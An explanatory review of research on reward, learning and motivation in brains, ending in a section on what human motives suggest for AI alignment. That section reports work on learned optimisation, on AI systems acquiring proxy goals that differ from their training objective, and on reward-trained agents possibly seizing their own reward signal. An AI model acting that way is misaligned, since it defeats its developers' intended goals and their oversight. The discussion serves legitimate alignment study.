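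Slower learning probably matters more for skills and habits that take months or years to develop. Nobody can hold a tennis serve in working memory, and a driver who brakes at a red light isn't recalling the last few times they did so. But these examples show only that a slow process is involved. It could be one that learns values or one that forms habits that don't depend on outcomes, and the human experiments described here are too short to distinguish the two.

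There is some evidence that dopamine affects both fast and slow learning. In *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning*, Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) gave 100 healthy adults a task like Collins's, with two to five pictures per block. Each person did the task on a placebo, on methylphenidate (which keeps dopamine active for longer) and on sulpiride (which blocks D2 receptors). A separate scan measured how fast each person's striatum made dopamine.

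People who made dopamine faster relied more on working memory, and sulpiride reduced this reliance. Methylphenidate instead increased how much people improved with each correct response. In the fitted model, it raised the learning rate of the slow process in people who made dopamine quickly, but that result was not significant after correction for the number of parameters tested. The model was also built on the assumption that the slow process learned from reward. If that process was really habit formation, methylphenidate may have helped people form habits faster.

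Westbrook told Dolan (2025, *Dopamine's role in learning may be broader than previously thought*) that the slow learning rates were "tiny" once the model included working memory. Without working memory, they would have had to be at least ten times larger. This is a problem for many older studies, including some of the drug studies above. A drug that improves working memory would appear to speed up value learning unless the researchers measured both.

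### Planning with a learned model

People can also choose well without a stored value for the action. A commuter who hears that a bridge has closed takes another route the same morning, without needing to be late several times first. This requires a model of the world, meaning knowledge of what each action leads to. The commuter uses it to predict the outcome of each route and picks the best. Researchers call this model-based learning, as opposed to model-free learning, in which people learn stored values directly from outcomes.

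The two make different predictions when an action has an unusual result. Suppose that a left-hand door leads to room A 80 per cent of the time and to room B otherwise, and that a right-hand door does the reverse. All the values start at 0.5. You choose left, end up in room B against the odds, and find a reward there. With a learning rate of 0.5, a model-free learner raises the value of the left door to 0.75 and chooses it again. A planner raises the value of room B to 0.75 instead, then works out what each door is worth:

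left = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55

right = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.70

The planner switches to the right door, although it has just won a reward by choosing the left one.

When Nathaniel Daw and colleagues gave people a task of this kind in 2011, the participants' choices mixed both methods. Kasenberg and colleagues analysed a version of the task for rats. The programs they found usually contained both planned and model-free values, but removing the model-free values made little or no difference to the programs' predictions.

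In planning, learning is a separate step from improving behaviour. The brain may change the parameters that predict where each door leads, and it could do this without any reward, as Costa and colleagues' rats did when they learned that one neutral sound followed another. Behaviour then improves because the person uses these predictions to search for a good action at the moment of choice. The same predictions can also be used for quite different goals, including ones that people set for themselves. An observer who looked only for reward-driven changes to a stored policy would miss this kind of learning.

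### Learning without changing synapses

Even the gradual updating of a value doesn't require a synapse to change. Imagine a neuron that excites itself through a connection of strength 0.9 and receives a reward signal through another of strength 0.1. If its activity is a and the reward is r, its next activity is

a ← 0.9a + 0.1r

This is the same as a ← a + 0.1(r − a), the standard rule for learning a value with a learning rate of 0.1. Five rewards of 1 raise the activity from 0 to 0.41. The neuron has learned to predict reward without any change in the strength of either connection.

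In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues based a theory of the prefrontal cortex on this idea. They trained an artificial network on many simple choice tasks, using reward prediction errors to change its weights. They then fixed the weights and gave it new tasks of the same kind. It still learned to choose the better option, because its activity carried a record of recent choices and rewards. In their theory, dopamine trains the synapses of the prefrontal cortex over many tasks, and the trained circuit then learns each new task through its activity alone.

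The network with memory that Eckstein and colleagues fitted works in a similar way. Its weights stay fixed while it predicts a person's choices, and only its internal activity changes. The same reward could produce very different values depending on what came before it, and these effects took up to several dozen trials to fade. But the researchers trained the network to copy people, not to earn points. Its success shows that changing activity is enough to imitate human learning over a few minutes, but doesn't show whether the brain learns that way.

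If the theory is right, the learning that psychologists usually measure in people is a product of optimisation rather than an example of it. The optimisation itself would be the slow changes in synapses that happened earlier in life or over many previous tasks. It would then be a mistake to compare a person's learning curve with the training curve of an artificial network.

Neural activity is poorly suited to holding memories for long, though, so what people remember after a task gives some indication of what their synapses have stored. After their last block, participants in Westbrook and colleagues' study took a surprise test on around 30 or 40 pictures from the whole session, in which they had to say which of two pictures had earned more points. They did better than chance, and better still when the difference in points was large. They also undervalued pictures from the larger blocks,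 as if the effort of remembering had made those points worth less. Working memory could not have held so many pictures for so long, so their synapses had probably stored some trace of past reward.

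## What is the objective, and does the brain represent it?

An engineer training a chess program by reinforcement learning writes a rule that gives it 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and everything the program learns about chess depends on that rule. Nobody writes such a rule for a person. Food and praise reach the brain as patterns of sensory activity, and some circuit has to treat them as good before they can act as rewards. *Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield, 2019) calls this the "reward paradox", because standard theory describes rewards as arriving from outside.

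Genes may determine what counts as a reward. Reward might also depend on the state of the body or on a person's current goal. A brain could combine all three, but each implies a different answer to what learning improves over a lifetime.

### Rewards that help an animal survive

Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, but offspring come too late and too rarely to teach an animal what to eat. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which rewards would serve the animal best instead. They start with a learner, a range of environments and a candidate reward function, which assigns a reward to each situation. The learner lives a whole life in each environment, learning only from those rewards, and a separate formula scores each life for fitness. The optimal reward function is the candidate with the highest average score.

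Their simulated animal lived for 75,000 time steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for every step on which it wasn't hungry. Water earned no fitness, but the animal could not eat while it was thirsty. Of the 3,240 reward functions the researchers tried, this one worked best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
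| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A meal relieved hunger for only one step, so the animal spent most of its life in the top row, where thirst lowered its reward by an extra 0.04. A function that rewarded only the relief of hunger did very poorly. Two-valued functions that could also punish hunger did better, but every function that beat the best of them penalised thirst. The penalty had to be the right size, because an animal rewarded too much for not being thirsty didn't eat often enough. The positions of food and water changed from one life to the next, so no reward function could specify them and the animal had to learn them.

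In another simulation, the food was in boxes, and the animal had to open a box and eat the food before it escaped. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps. The best reward function penalised a newly opened box less than most other situations (−0.01 against −0.05). The animal therefore practised opening boxes before there was any food, and could eat as soon as food appeared. A psychologist watching it would call this play or curiosity. Singh and colleagues conclude that curiosity can be a primary reward, just as food is.

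These simulations show which rewards selection should favour, but not how those rewards evolve. The researchers tested every function on a list and had decided in advance that hunger and thirst could affect reward. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) models evolution more closely by letting rewards for eating and moving change through simulated births and deaths. In its simulations, evolution stopped when food was too plentiful, and rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food.

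### How a fixed circuit could respond to a friend

It is fairly easy to see how genes could make sugar rewarding, because the tongue detects it. Friendship is harder to explain because, as Byrnes points out, genes can't directly connect instincts to content the brain hasn't learned yet. Adam Marblestone, who co-wrote the 2016 paper on the brain's many cost functions, describes Byrnes's proposed solution in the magazine Asterisk.

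In Byrnes's model, the learning subsystem consists of the regions that learn from scratch, such as the cortex and striatum. The steering subsystem is largely innate and consists mostly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It runs reflexes and supplies the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem, but it has no concept of a friend.

Learned predictors, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, connect the two. Each one receives input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem, such as crying, goosebumps or laughter. Laughter might work like this:

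1. A circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter when a baby detects mild signs of danger, such as tickling, but is otherwise safe.
2. A predictor strengthens its inputs from whichever cortical neurons help it to predict the laughter.
3. As the child grows, neurons that represent a playmate or a joke come to predict laughter too.
4. The predictor's output feeds back to the steering subsystem, which can now respond to the joke although nobody is tickling the child.

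The innate circuit only needs input from a predictor whose output always means "laughter is likely", so it doesn't have to find the neurons that represent the playmate. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors, including one that predicts how rewarding a thought is overall. Shame at a mistake in front of an admired colleague would arise in a similar way.

The main anatomical evidence comes from recent catalogues of cell types in the mouse brain. Chen and Macosko (2026) report in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that neurons are most varied in the hypothalamus, brainstem and other deep regions, although the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons. They propose that learning regions grow by repeating the same few circuits, while the steering subsystem needs new cell types for each new task. In rodents, stimulating specific groups of cells in these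 deep regions can produce thirst, itch or nausea. In people, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has caused despair and shame.

This is good evidence that genes specify these regions in detail, but weaker evidence that the detail concerns reward, because reflexes need specialised cells too. One of Chen and Macosko's examples is swallowing, which requires precise coordination of dozens of muscles. They also credit Byrnes with inspiring their distinction between the subsystems, so they did not arrive at it independently.

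The predictors are the most speculative part. Byrnes expects most of them to be in and around the striatum, but Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details". He points to fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre and could therefore train many separate predictors. Dopamine in the zebra finch depends on how well the bird's song matches a learned standard, which shows that reward can depend on something an animal has learned. Neither example shows an innate social reward responding to an abstract concept.

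### Reward as a return to balance

Even an innate reward can change with the state of the body. Water is worth more to a thirsty animal, and Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn this into a formula. They describe the body by a list of quantities, such as water, glucose and temperature, each with an ideal level or setpoint. The drive, D, is the distance between the body's present state and its setpoints. With two quantities, h₁ and h₂, and setpoints h₁* and h₂*, a simple version is

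D = √[(h₁* − h₁)² + (h₂* − h₂)²]

The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of water and 4 units short of food, so its drive is 5. Drinking 3 units of water reduces the drive to 4, giving a reward of 1. Drinking another 3 units would overshoot the setpoint for water and raise the drive back to 5, giving a reward of −1. The reward for the same drink therefore changes with the animal's internal state, without any learning.

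Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal maximising its discounted reward also minimises its discounted distance from the setpoints. This result depends on discounting. If the drive starts at 4 and ends at 0, the undiscounted rewards add up to 4 however long the animal waits, so it has no reason to hurry. With a discount factor of 0.9 per hour, reducing the drive to 0 immediately is worth 4, and doing so an hour later is worth 3.6.

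The objective in this model is to keep the body's internal state stable, and an animal can learn to counteract a disturbance before it happens. In one experiment, animals always got the same cue before a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The injections cooled them less and less over eight days. When the cue then came without alcohol, their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to counteract the expected drop.

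Theories of this kind have trouble explaining why animals keep eating after food is put directly into their stomachs, or why they drink saccharin, which has no nutritional value. One reply is that the brain estimates an outcome's effect on the body from its taste, and the estimate can be wrong. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) built this idea into a model of rats that lack sodium, in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*. The model reproduced two findings. Sodium-deprived rats drink a lithium salt as readily as ordinary salt, probably because the two taste alike, and rats' dopamine response to a salty taste depends on how much sodium the body needs.

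### The lever that meant salt

If the brain simply stored a value for each cue, a new bodily need would change an animal's response to the cue only after the animal had tried the outcome in that state. Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested this with 12 rats in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. Whenever one metal lever came out of the wall, a solution about three times as salty as seawater flowed through a tube into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar water, and a third lever signalled nothing. The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

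After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimicked a severe lack of sodium, a state these animals had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, although the salt paired with it had always tasted disgusting to them. They treated the other two levers as before. Several days later, when the rats' sodium was back to normal, the salt lever attracted them much less.

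A temporal-difference learner that had stored only a negative value for the lever would have stayed away, because nothing had happened since training to correct that value. The rats must have remembered that the lever meant a salty taste, then worked out the taste's value anew. In Robinson and Berridge's model, the learned value r becomes r + log κ, where κ reflects the current state of the brain and body. Normally κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so a lever with a value of −1 stays at −1. If κ rises to 20, the lever's value rises by about 3, to 2. The formula describes the reversal, but it doesn't explain how the brain applies the adjustment to the salt lever and not to the sugar lever.

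Some learned behaviour adjusts more slowly. In other experiments, rats could get salt only by performing a learned action. When they lacked sodium, they did not try harder until they had tasted salt in that state. The brain therefore seems to recalculate some motives immediately and store others. One can still call the rat's reward function fixed if the state of its body is one of the inputs.

### Goals as rewards

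People also work hard at puzzles and climb mountains when finishing is the only apparent reward. Juechems and Summerfield extend the homeostatic formula to cover this by proposing that people learn new setpoints, such as a career or financial security. If a student is ten exams away from becoming a lawyer, passing one reduces the distance to nine and gives her a reward of 1. Passing the same exam would give no such reward to someone with no interest in law. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) also argues that living agents typically have no "ground-truth" reward function, because reward depends on the goals they are pursuing at the time.

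Some evidence comes from a brain-imaging experiment in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Their pay depended on how many they had of the scarcer animal. Their choices reflected both how many animals were on offer and which kind the zoo was short of. Activity in part of the frontal cortex tracked how much a choice restored the balance, regardless of the total number of animals. However, Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that the conclusions are limited because the animals were converted into money.

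In *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (2023), Molinaro and Collins point out that theories of learning often take goals as given. They later tested how people learn from a goal they have only just been assigned, in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2026). They adapted Collins's earlier picture-and-key task, with six pictures per block. In some blocks, a correct response earned a point. In others, it produced an abstract image they had labelled the "goal" at the start of the trial, while an error produced a "nongoal" image.

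People learned from the abstract images, but not as well as from points. In the first experiment, with 54 participants, accuracy was lower than with points even when a whole block used a single goal image, and it fell further as the number of goal images rose from one to four. People seem to have kept the whole set in mind, because accuracy fell with more goals even though only one mattered on each trial.

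The second experiment, with 51 participants, used eight coloured shapes, half of them goals. In some blocks, a simple rule such as "all the filled shapes" identified every goal. In others, people had to consider shape, colour and fill together. Accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher with the simple rule, although each goal appeared equally often in both conditions. Molinaro and Collins think people gradually replace a list of goals with a compact rule, which leaves more working memory free for learning the keys. People who recognised the goals faster in one condition than in another also tended to learn better in it, which supports this explanation but is only a correlation.

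These experiments show that a meaningless image can serve as a sign of success within seconds. They don't show that the image acts on synapses in the way that juice does, because participants could have remembered which key produced the goal image. Collins's earlier work suggests that much of the learning in such tasks relies on working memory. But learning from new goals was harder than learning from points, and the two should be equally easy if reward were just whatever a person currently wants.

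### Where the goals come from

The view that goals define reward has to explain how people acquire their goals. De Font-Reaulx (2026) argues in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a set of talk slides, that this leads to a regress. People seem to learn many of their goals, and this kind of learning needs an objective, which on this view must itself be a goal.

Suppose the student came to want a legal career because her aunt's approval felt good. Approval was then the reward that made the career a goal. If approval was rewarding because of some earlier goal, we still have to explain how she acquired that goal. If it was innately rewarding, goals add to a system of innate rewards and can't replace it.

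Defenders can escape the regress by denying that people acquire goals through optimisation. Participants in Molinaro and Collins's experiments got their goals from instructions, and people often copy goals from those around them. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that sticking to a chosen goal sustains motivation when there are no immediate rewards. But the theory still has to explain why people adopt some goals and reject others.

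De Font-Reaulx doesn't think innate reward signals can be the objective either. If they were, science and love would matter to people only as ways to trigger the signals, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that triggered them directly. Whether people do pursue the signal is a separate question, but he thinks this view misdescribes what they are trying to achieve.

### Reward as evidence

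In his view, both problems arise because theorists use one quantity for two purposes. In standard reinforcement learning, the learner uses reward to correct its estimates and also tries to maximise that reward. De Font-Reaulx separates these roles, proposing that the mind tries to maximise a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and that reward signals are evidence about it. He compares this to vision, where the brain uses the image on the retina as evidence of how far away an object is.

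Other evidence can then change what a person wants. Someone who reads that a doughnut has 600 calories may want it less without taking a bite, just as someone who knows about an optical illusion stops trusting their eyes about it.

The mathematics of temporal-difference learning barely changes. The reward signal, treated as an observation o, replaces the reward r in the error. If the learner stores a separate estimate for each situation, its estimates still converge on the right values as long as o equals basic value on average. If eating a certain food has a basic value of 1 and produces signals of 0.5 and 1.5 equally often, the learner will settle on 1. But if a sweetener has a basic value of 0 and always produces a signal of 1, the learner will also settle on 1, and more experience won't correct the estimate.

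This account fits the sodium experiments well. A salty taste is usually good evidence that a drink will restore the body's sodium, and the lithium salt is misleading evidence. A physiologist can measure the quantity that the taste helps to predict, but nobody can do this for friendship or justice. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value only by what it does in the mind, which is to regulate motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines a man, Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness, and argues that we could explain Kurt's behaviour even if nothing in the world were holy. This definition avoids committing him to objective values but makes the theory hard to test. If a drug changes what someone wants, an experimenter with no independent measure of basic value can't tell whether the drug distorted the person's estimate of basic value or changed the basic value itself.

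### Does the brain store values at all?

The homeostatic model and its extension to goals both put outcomes as different as water and a passed exam on a single scale. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally does this. By "value" they mean the worth of a single item on a scale common to all goods, which is closer to what reinforcement learning calls reward than to a prediction of future reward. They accept that the brain can calculate this value when it has to, but don't think most choices depend on it.

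Most of the claimed evidence for stored values comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes. In an early experiment, neurons there responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. A fixed stored value should not depend on what else is available, although the neurons might just be adjusting to the range of rewards on offer. Researchers also usually infer value from choices, so anything that influences choice, such as attention, will correlate with the inferred value.

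Hayden and Niv suggest a stricter test. An animal would see two cues together, each signalling 0.1 ml of juice, and the experimenter would check whether the neurons respond as they do to a single cue for 0.2 ml. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had done this.

They propose instead that the brain learns a policy directly. If four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the learner may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0 to choose them. It always chooses one of the best actions, but it has no record that 2 drops are better than 1 or that the last two actions are equally good.

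In one experiment, people learned which of two options won more often, and separately which of two others lost less often. When they later had to choose between the poorer winning option and the better losing one, they tended to choose the losing one. This makes no sense if they had stored what each option was worth, but it fits a policy, because the losing option had been the one to choose in its own pair. (An account in which values adjust to each context could also explain it.)

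A group can even choose well without any member working out the full value of an option. The possible homes for a swarm of bees differ in about 20 ways that matter. Each scout roughly assesses only three or four of these features and advertises the site if it seems good enough. Scouts for different sites then compete for followers until one site wins.

The actor–critic model, which Hayden and Niv favour as an example, still uses rewards and a value for each situation to train its policy. They also accept that adding up different kinds of reward requires some common scale, though not one as consistent as economists assume. Their argument is therefore compatible with the dopamine signals and the value-like activity in the striatum, and mainly challenges the idea that the brain stores a value for every good. A brain without those stored values could still get steadily better at obtaining reward,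 as Williams's REINFORCE rule does without representing expected reward anywhere.

Some neuroscientists object to calling any of this "reinforcement learning" because the term suggests that reward is something in the environment and that the brain maximises an exponentially discounted sum of future rewards. Singh and colleagues had already answered the first objection by placing the source of reward inside the animal. Byrnes defends the name because psychologists used it long before computer scientists did, for processes that make an animal repeat whatever turned out well.

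In that broad sense, even a headless insect can do it. In experiments on such insects, one leg touched salt water whenever it extended far enough, shocking both that leg and a leg of a second insect. The leg whose position controlled the shocks learned to stay bent, and later avoided the water significantly more often than the other leg did. If a nerve cord can learn this much, the name alone doesn't show whether a human brain represents an objective.

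## Do people come to want what their reward signal rewards?

A child who loves ice cream does so partly because sugar triggers reward, but the child may not want reward itself. This difference matters to AI alignment researchers because engineers train capable AI systems partly by reward, and those systems may end up pursuing something other than what the engineers rewarded. People are general learners partly trained by reward, so human motives may be a clue to what such training produces. How good a clue they are depends on which process in human history one compares with AI training.

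### Two analogies

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) compares training with evolution. The paper calls a system an optimiser only if it searches among options for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. In this comparison, evolution searched for organisms that spread their genes and produced human brains, which do some searching of their own when they plan. The brain's objective differs from evolution's, since people care about food, company and avoiding pain, and some choose to have no children.

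Such substitutes are much easier to pursue. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Early humans couldn't have learned that genes exist. An AI system could also learn a substitute goal. If every door in a set of training mazes is red, a system rewarded for reaching doors may learn to seek red things, and nobody will notice until it meets a blue door. Closing this gap between the training objective and the system's own objective is called the inner alignment problem. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison with evolution no more than "an evocative analogy".

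In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), Steven Byrnes instead likens evolution to an engineer, the genome to the code the engineer writes, learning within a lifetime to the training run, and the adult to the trained system. A taste for sweet food shows how much the two comparisons differ.

| | Evolution as training | A lifetime as training |
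|---|---|---|
| What training adjusts | Genomes, over generations | Synapses in one brain |
| What it favours | Leaving descendants | Whatever triggers reward, including sugar |
| What it produces | A brain that finds sugar rewarding | A person who loves ice cream |
| The mismatch | People seek sweetness even when it does nothing for their reproduction | People want ice cream, rather than the reward signal it triggers |

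People's wants can differ from what made a reward useful, or from what their reward signal rewards. Someone who enjoys a diet drink shows the first mismatch, because the drink provides sweetness without the calories that made sweetness useful. The drink doesn't show the second, because the person is doing what their reward function encourages, and any mistake lies in the function. The second mismatch would appear if the same person refused an electrode that triggered far more reward than any drink.

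Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, also favours the lifetime comparison. He argues that if you already know a person's reward circuits, learning rules and experiences, knowing how humans evolved tells you nothing more about that person's values. He also argues that evolution had no chance to make people want genetic fitness, because no ancestor had the concept and so there was no variation for selection to act on. Lifetimes also provide more cases to study, since humans evolved once and billions of people have grown up. Their brains are very similar, though, so these are far from billions of independent tests. Pope later said he had come to put much more weight on results from machine learning itself.

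### Reward as a shaper of habits

In 2022, Alex Turner argued that reward shapes a learner without becoming its goal. In the REINFORCE rule, for example, reward affects how a synapse changes but needn't be among the inputs that determine whether the neuron fires. If an engineer stopped supplying rewards and froze the weights after training, the network would behave as before. On this view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. When you eat a pizza with friends, those computations are mostly about the friends, the restaurant and the slice in front of you, so you come to care about them.

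Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. If the robot later learns what the button does, it could press the button itself, but its training has strengthened thoughts about rubbish, which give it no particular reason to do so. It may even have a reason not to, because it can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button and neglect the rubbish. A person who has never tried heroin can avoid it for a similar reason.

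There are theorems that certain learners eventually find the most rewarding policy if they keep trying every action in every situation. These theorems seem to contradict Turner, but they don't apply to people, who would soon die or become addicted to something if they explored that way.

Turner has since narrowed the argument to algorithms like REINFORCE that adjust a policy directly, without planning. In 2025 he acknowledged that language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. They may therefore already have thoughts about obtaining reward, which reinforcement learning could strengthen.

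### Shard theory

Pope and Turner extended this idea to human motives in their shard theory. They assume that most of the cortex learns from scratch, that the brain constantly learns to predict its input, and that fairly simple innate circuits supply reward. Their main example is a baby who tastes apple juice. Reward first strengthens a reflex, such as reaching for a juice pouch in view. Once the baby can represent a pouch that is out of sight, reward also strengthens turning round to get it. Over time these habits of thought combine into a "shard", a set of influences on decisions that similar past rewards have built.

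A person has many shards, and each is most active in situations like those that formed it. When the person plans, the active shards push them towards different outcomes. The juice shard pushes towards plans that lead to juice, and would weigh against a plan to stimulate the brain's sugar-reward circuit directly, because someone who did that all day would drink less juice. The theory also offers an explanation for why people will ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them but won't give the price of the shoes to save one abroad. Most of the rewards that built their concern for children came from children they could see.

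The explanation is plausible, but it came after the fact, and a more conventional theory of habit or empathy could give much the same one. The theory does rule out some outcomes, such as tall sunflowers making people timid, since nothing in most people's past would have rewarded timidity near sunflowers. It has more trouble explaining emotions like embarrassment over a drunken text message. Pope and Turner admit that they don't really understand how a simple innate circuit could recognise and penalise that situation.

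The rats that approached the salt lever are also a problem for shard theory, because no past reward could have built a habit of seeking salt. An innate circuit must have made the idea of salt attractive once their bodies lacked sodium. Shard theory could allow for this by letting the body's state alter the shards' bids, but then past reinforcement would no longer fully explain what the animal wants.

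### Is the human case good evidence?

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that people are a poor test of Turner's claim because reward learning is only part of what their brains do. Evolution could have added other mechanisms that make people care about their children or fear death. If so, people might care about the outside world even if learners trained purely by reward usually come to care about reward itself.

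Turner and Christiano tried to estimate how strong this evidence is. Turner guessed that if reward learners usually come to want reward, there was about a 20 per cent chance that humans would still care about the world. If that chance is 80 per cent when reward learners usually come to want other things, the fact that humans do care about the world would multiply the odds in favour of Turner's view by four, moving someone from even odds to 80 per cent. Christiano thought the multiplier should be at most 1.25, which would move the same person only to about 56 per cent.

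Much of their disagreement comes from how strongly they think evolution would have selected against people who wanted only reward. Turner pointed out that a parent who wanted only the good feeling of seeing a son thrive would still feed and protect him. But such a parent would have little reason to die for him. Turner conceded that this counted somewhat against his view, though a parent might have learned to value the status that comes with sacrifice.

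Byrnes is between the two. He thinks "reinforcement learner" is a fair description of the brain, even though the brain also contains, for example, innate circuits that control the heart. But people plan, so arguments about algorithms that don't plan can't settle what people want. He would say only that a reward-trained agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. Some critics go further and expect that a planner that predicts its own rewards well will eventually work out what reward is, and then aim for it.

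In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes argues that people needn't come to want reward above everything else. In his model, whenever reward differs from what a planner's desires predicted, a simple learning process adjusts the appeal of whatever the planner is thinking about. The planner is usually thinking about something like food or a friend, and only occasionally about the reward signal itself. Byrnes therefore expects most people to have a weak drive to wirehead (stimulate their own reward signal directly) that competes with everything else they want.

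He also gives a reason why ordinary objects tend to get the credit first. A child learns early that candy predicts a certain reward, and only years later that activity in certain neurons predicts it too. By then candy already predicts the reward fully, so blocking keeps the idea of the neurons from gaining any appeal.

### The objection from heritability

Critics of shard theory also say that genetic findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that experience builds values out of a few crude innate rewards. In 2015, Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined twin studies of 17,804 traits, covering more than 14 million pairs of twins. On average, genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation between people, while growing up in the same household usually accounted for little. Political attitudes are about 40 per cent heritable, and religious and moral values are partly heritable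 too.

However, heritability measures how much genes contribute to differences between people, not how each person acquired a trait. Suppose that a person's liking for sweet food equals their innate sensitivity to sugar multiplied by the number of sweet things they have eaten. Two people who have each eaten 100, with sensitivities of 0.01 and 0.02, end up with likings of 1 and 2. The difference is entirely genetic, yet neither would like sweet food without having eaten any. Pope accepts that genes may explain about half of the variation in values, and says that shard theory concerns how they do so.

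This reply works well for food. For political attitudes, it requires a long chain of causes from innate settings to opinions about taxes, which nobody has traced. A shared home also has only a small effect, which is a problem for a theory in which reward from parents should matter, although siblings in the same home do have different experiences. Twin studies compare people within a culture, so they can't detect values that everyone in it learns.

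### Pressing the button

Experiments with electrodes test more directly whether learners pursue the signal itself. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send current into parts of their own brains. In later experiments, some rats pressed thousands of times an hour. When rats had one hour a day to either eat or press, some pressed until they starved.

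The rats' lever pressing shows how strongly direct stimulation can reinforce an action, but it doesn't show that a rat has reward as its goal. Each rat had no interest in the lever until it had received the current. After that, habit was enough to keep it pressing, even if it had no idea what the current did. Turner's account and the view that animals pursue reward predict the same behaviour here.

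People can describe what they want, so their cases are more informative. In the early 1970s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath let a man known as B-19 stimulate his own brain by pressing a button. The experiment is now notorious because it aimed to change the man's sexual orientation. He pressed the button more than a thousand times in a session and protested when Heath's team took it away. In 1986, doctors described a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus for chronic pain. She stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her family to keep the device from her, but soon demanded it back.

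Her case fits Byrnes's picture of competing desires better than the idea of a single goal, because someone who wanted only the stimulation would not have asked her family to hide the stimulator. But neither case shows how common such behaviour would be, and an electrode in the thalamus may not affect the signal that trains the striatum.

Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*, argues that an addictive drug can give a person a new goal, much as a delicious new food does, but only after they have taken it. People who know this can protect their present goals by never trying the drug. He regards this as a human form of inner misalignment, because the person deliberately avoids what the reward system would reinforce.

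Drugs and electrodes may also prevent blocking. If they raise dopamine regardless of what the brain expects, the prediction error never goes away and the desire keeps growing. David Redish proposed a model of addiction based on this idea in 2004. A later experiment counted against its simplest version, because rats that had already learned that one cue predicted cocaine learned less about a second cue added to it, as they would have with food.

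### Wanting and liking

People can pursue something strongly without enjoying it. Kent Berridge, who also worked on the salt-lever experiment, separates "wanting", the pull that a reward or its cue exerts, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it. He judges liking in rats by their facial expressions, since they lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, as human infants do.

Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in their striatum stop seeking food and will starve unless someone feeds them, but they still lick their lips normally when sugar reaches their tongues. Mice with unusually high dopamine run faster towards a sweet reward but show no more sign of enjoying it. When Berridge and Elliot Valenstein made rats eat eagerly by stimulating the hypothalamus, the rats' faces showed no increase in liking, and if anything more disgust. Opioids in small "hotspots" of the brain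 do increase liking.

Drugs for Parkinson's disease suggest a similar separation in people. Some of these drugs, called dopamine agonists, imitate dopamine at its receptors. A survey of 3,090 patients, published by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues in 2010, found compulsive gambling, buying, eating or sexual behaviour in 17 per cent of those taking an agonist, compared with 7 per cent of the others. The survey couldn't prove that the drugs caused these problems, but they often fade when patients stop taking the drugs, and they also occur in people who take agonists for restless legs. In a small brain-imaging study, Andrew Evans and colleagues found that patients who took their medication compulsively released more dopamine in the ventral striatum after a dose than other patients did. The amount released correlated with how much they wanted the drug, but not with how much they liked it.

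These patients' compulsions are directed at slot machines and shops, not at dopamine. We would expect this if dopamine makes particular things attractive, whether by teaching the brain to value them or by increasing their pull in the moment. Berridge emphasises the second, and the drug studies don't separate the two well. His distinction between wanting and liking also means that someone who lives for pleasure isn't necessarily pursuing the reward signal, since pleasure and the signal that changes synapses may occur separately.

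### People who refuse

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether you would plug into a machine that gave you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life. Most people say no, apparently because they want to do things and not merely feel as if they had. Felipe De Brigard later told people that they were already in such a machine and asked whether they would like to leave. Roughly half chose to stay, so some of the original refusals must reflect a preference for the life people already have.

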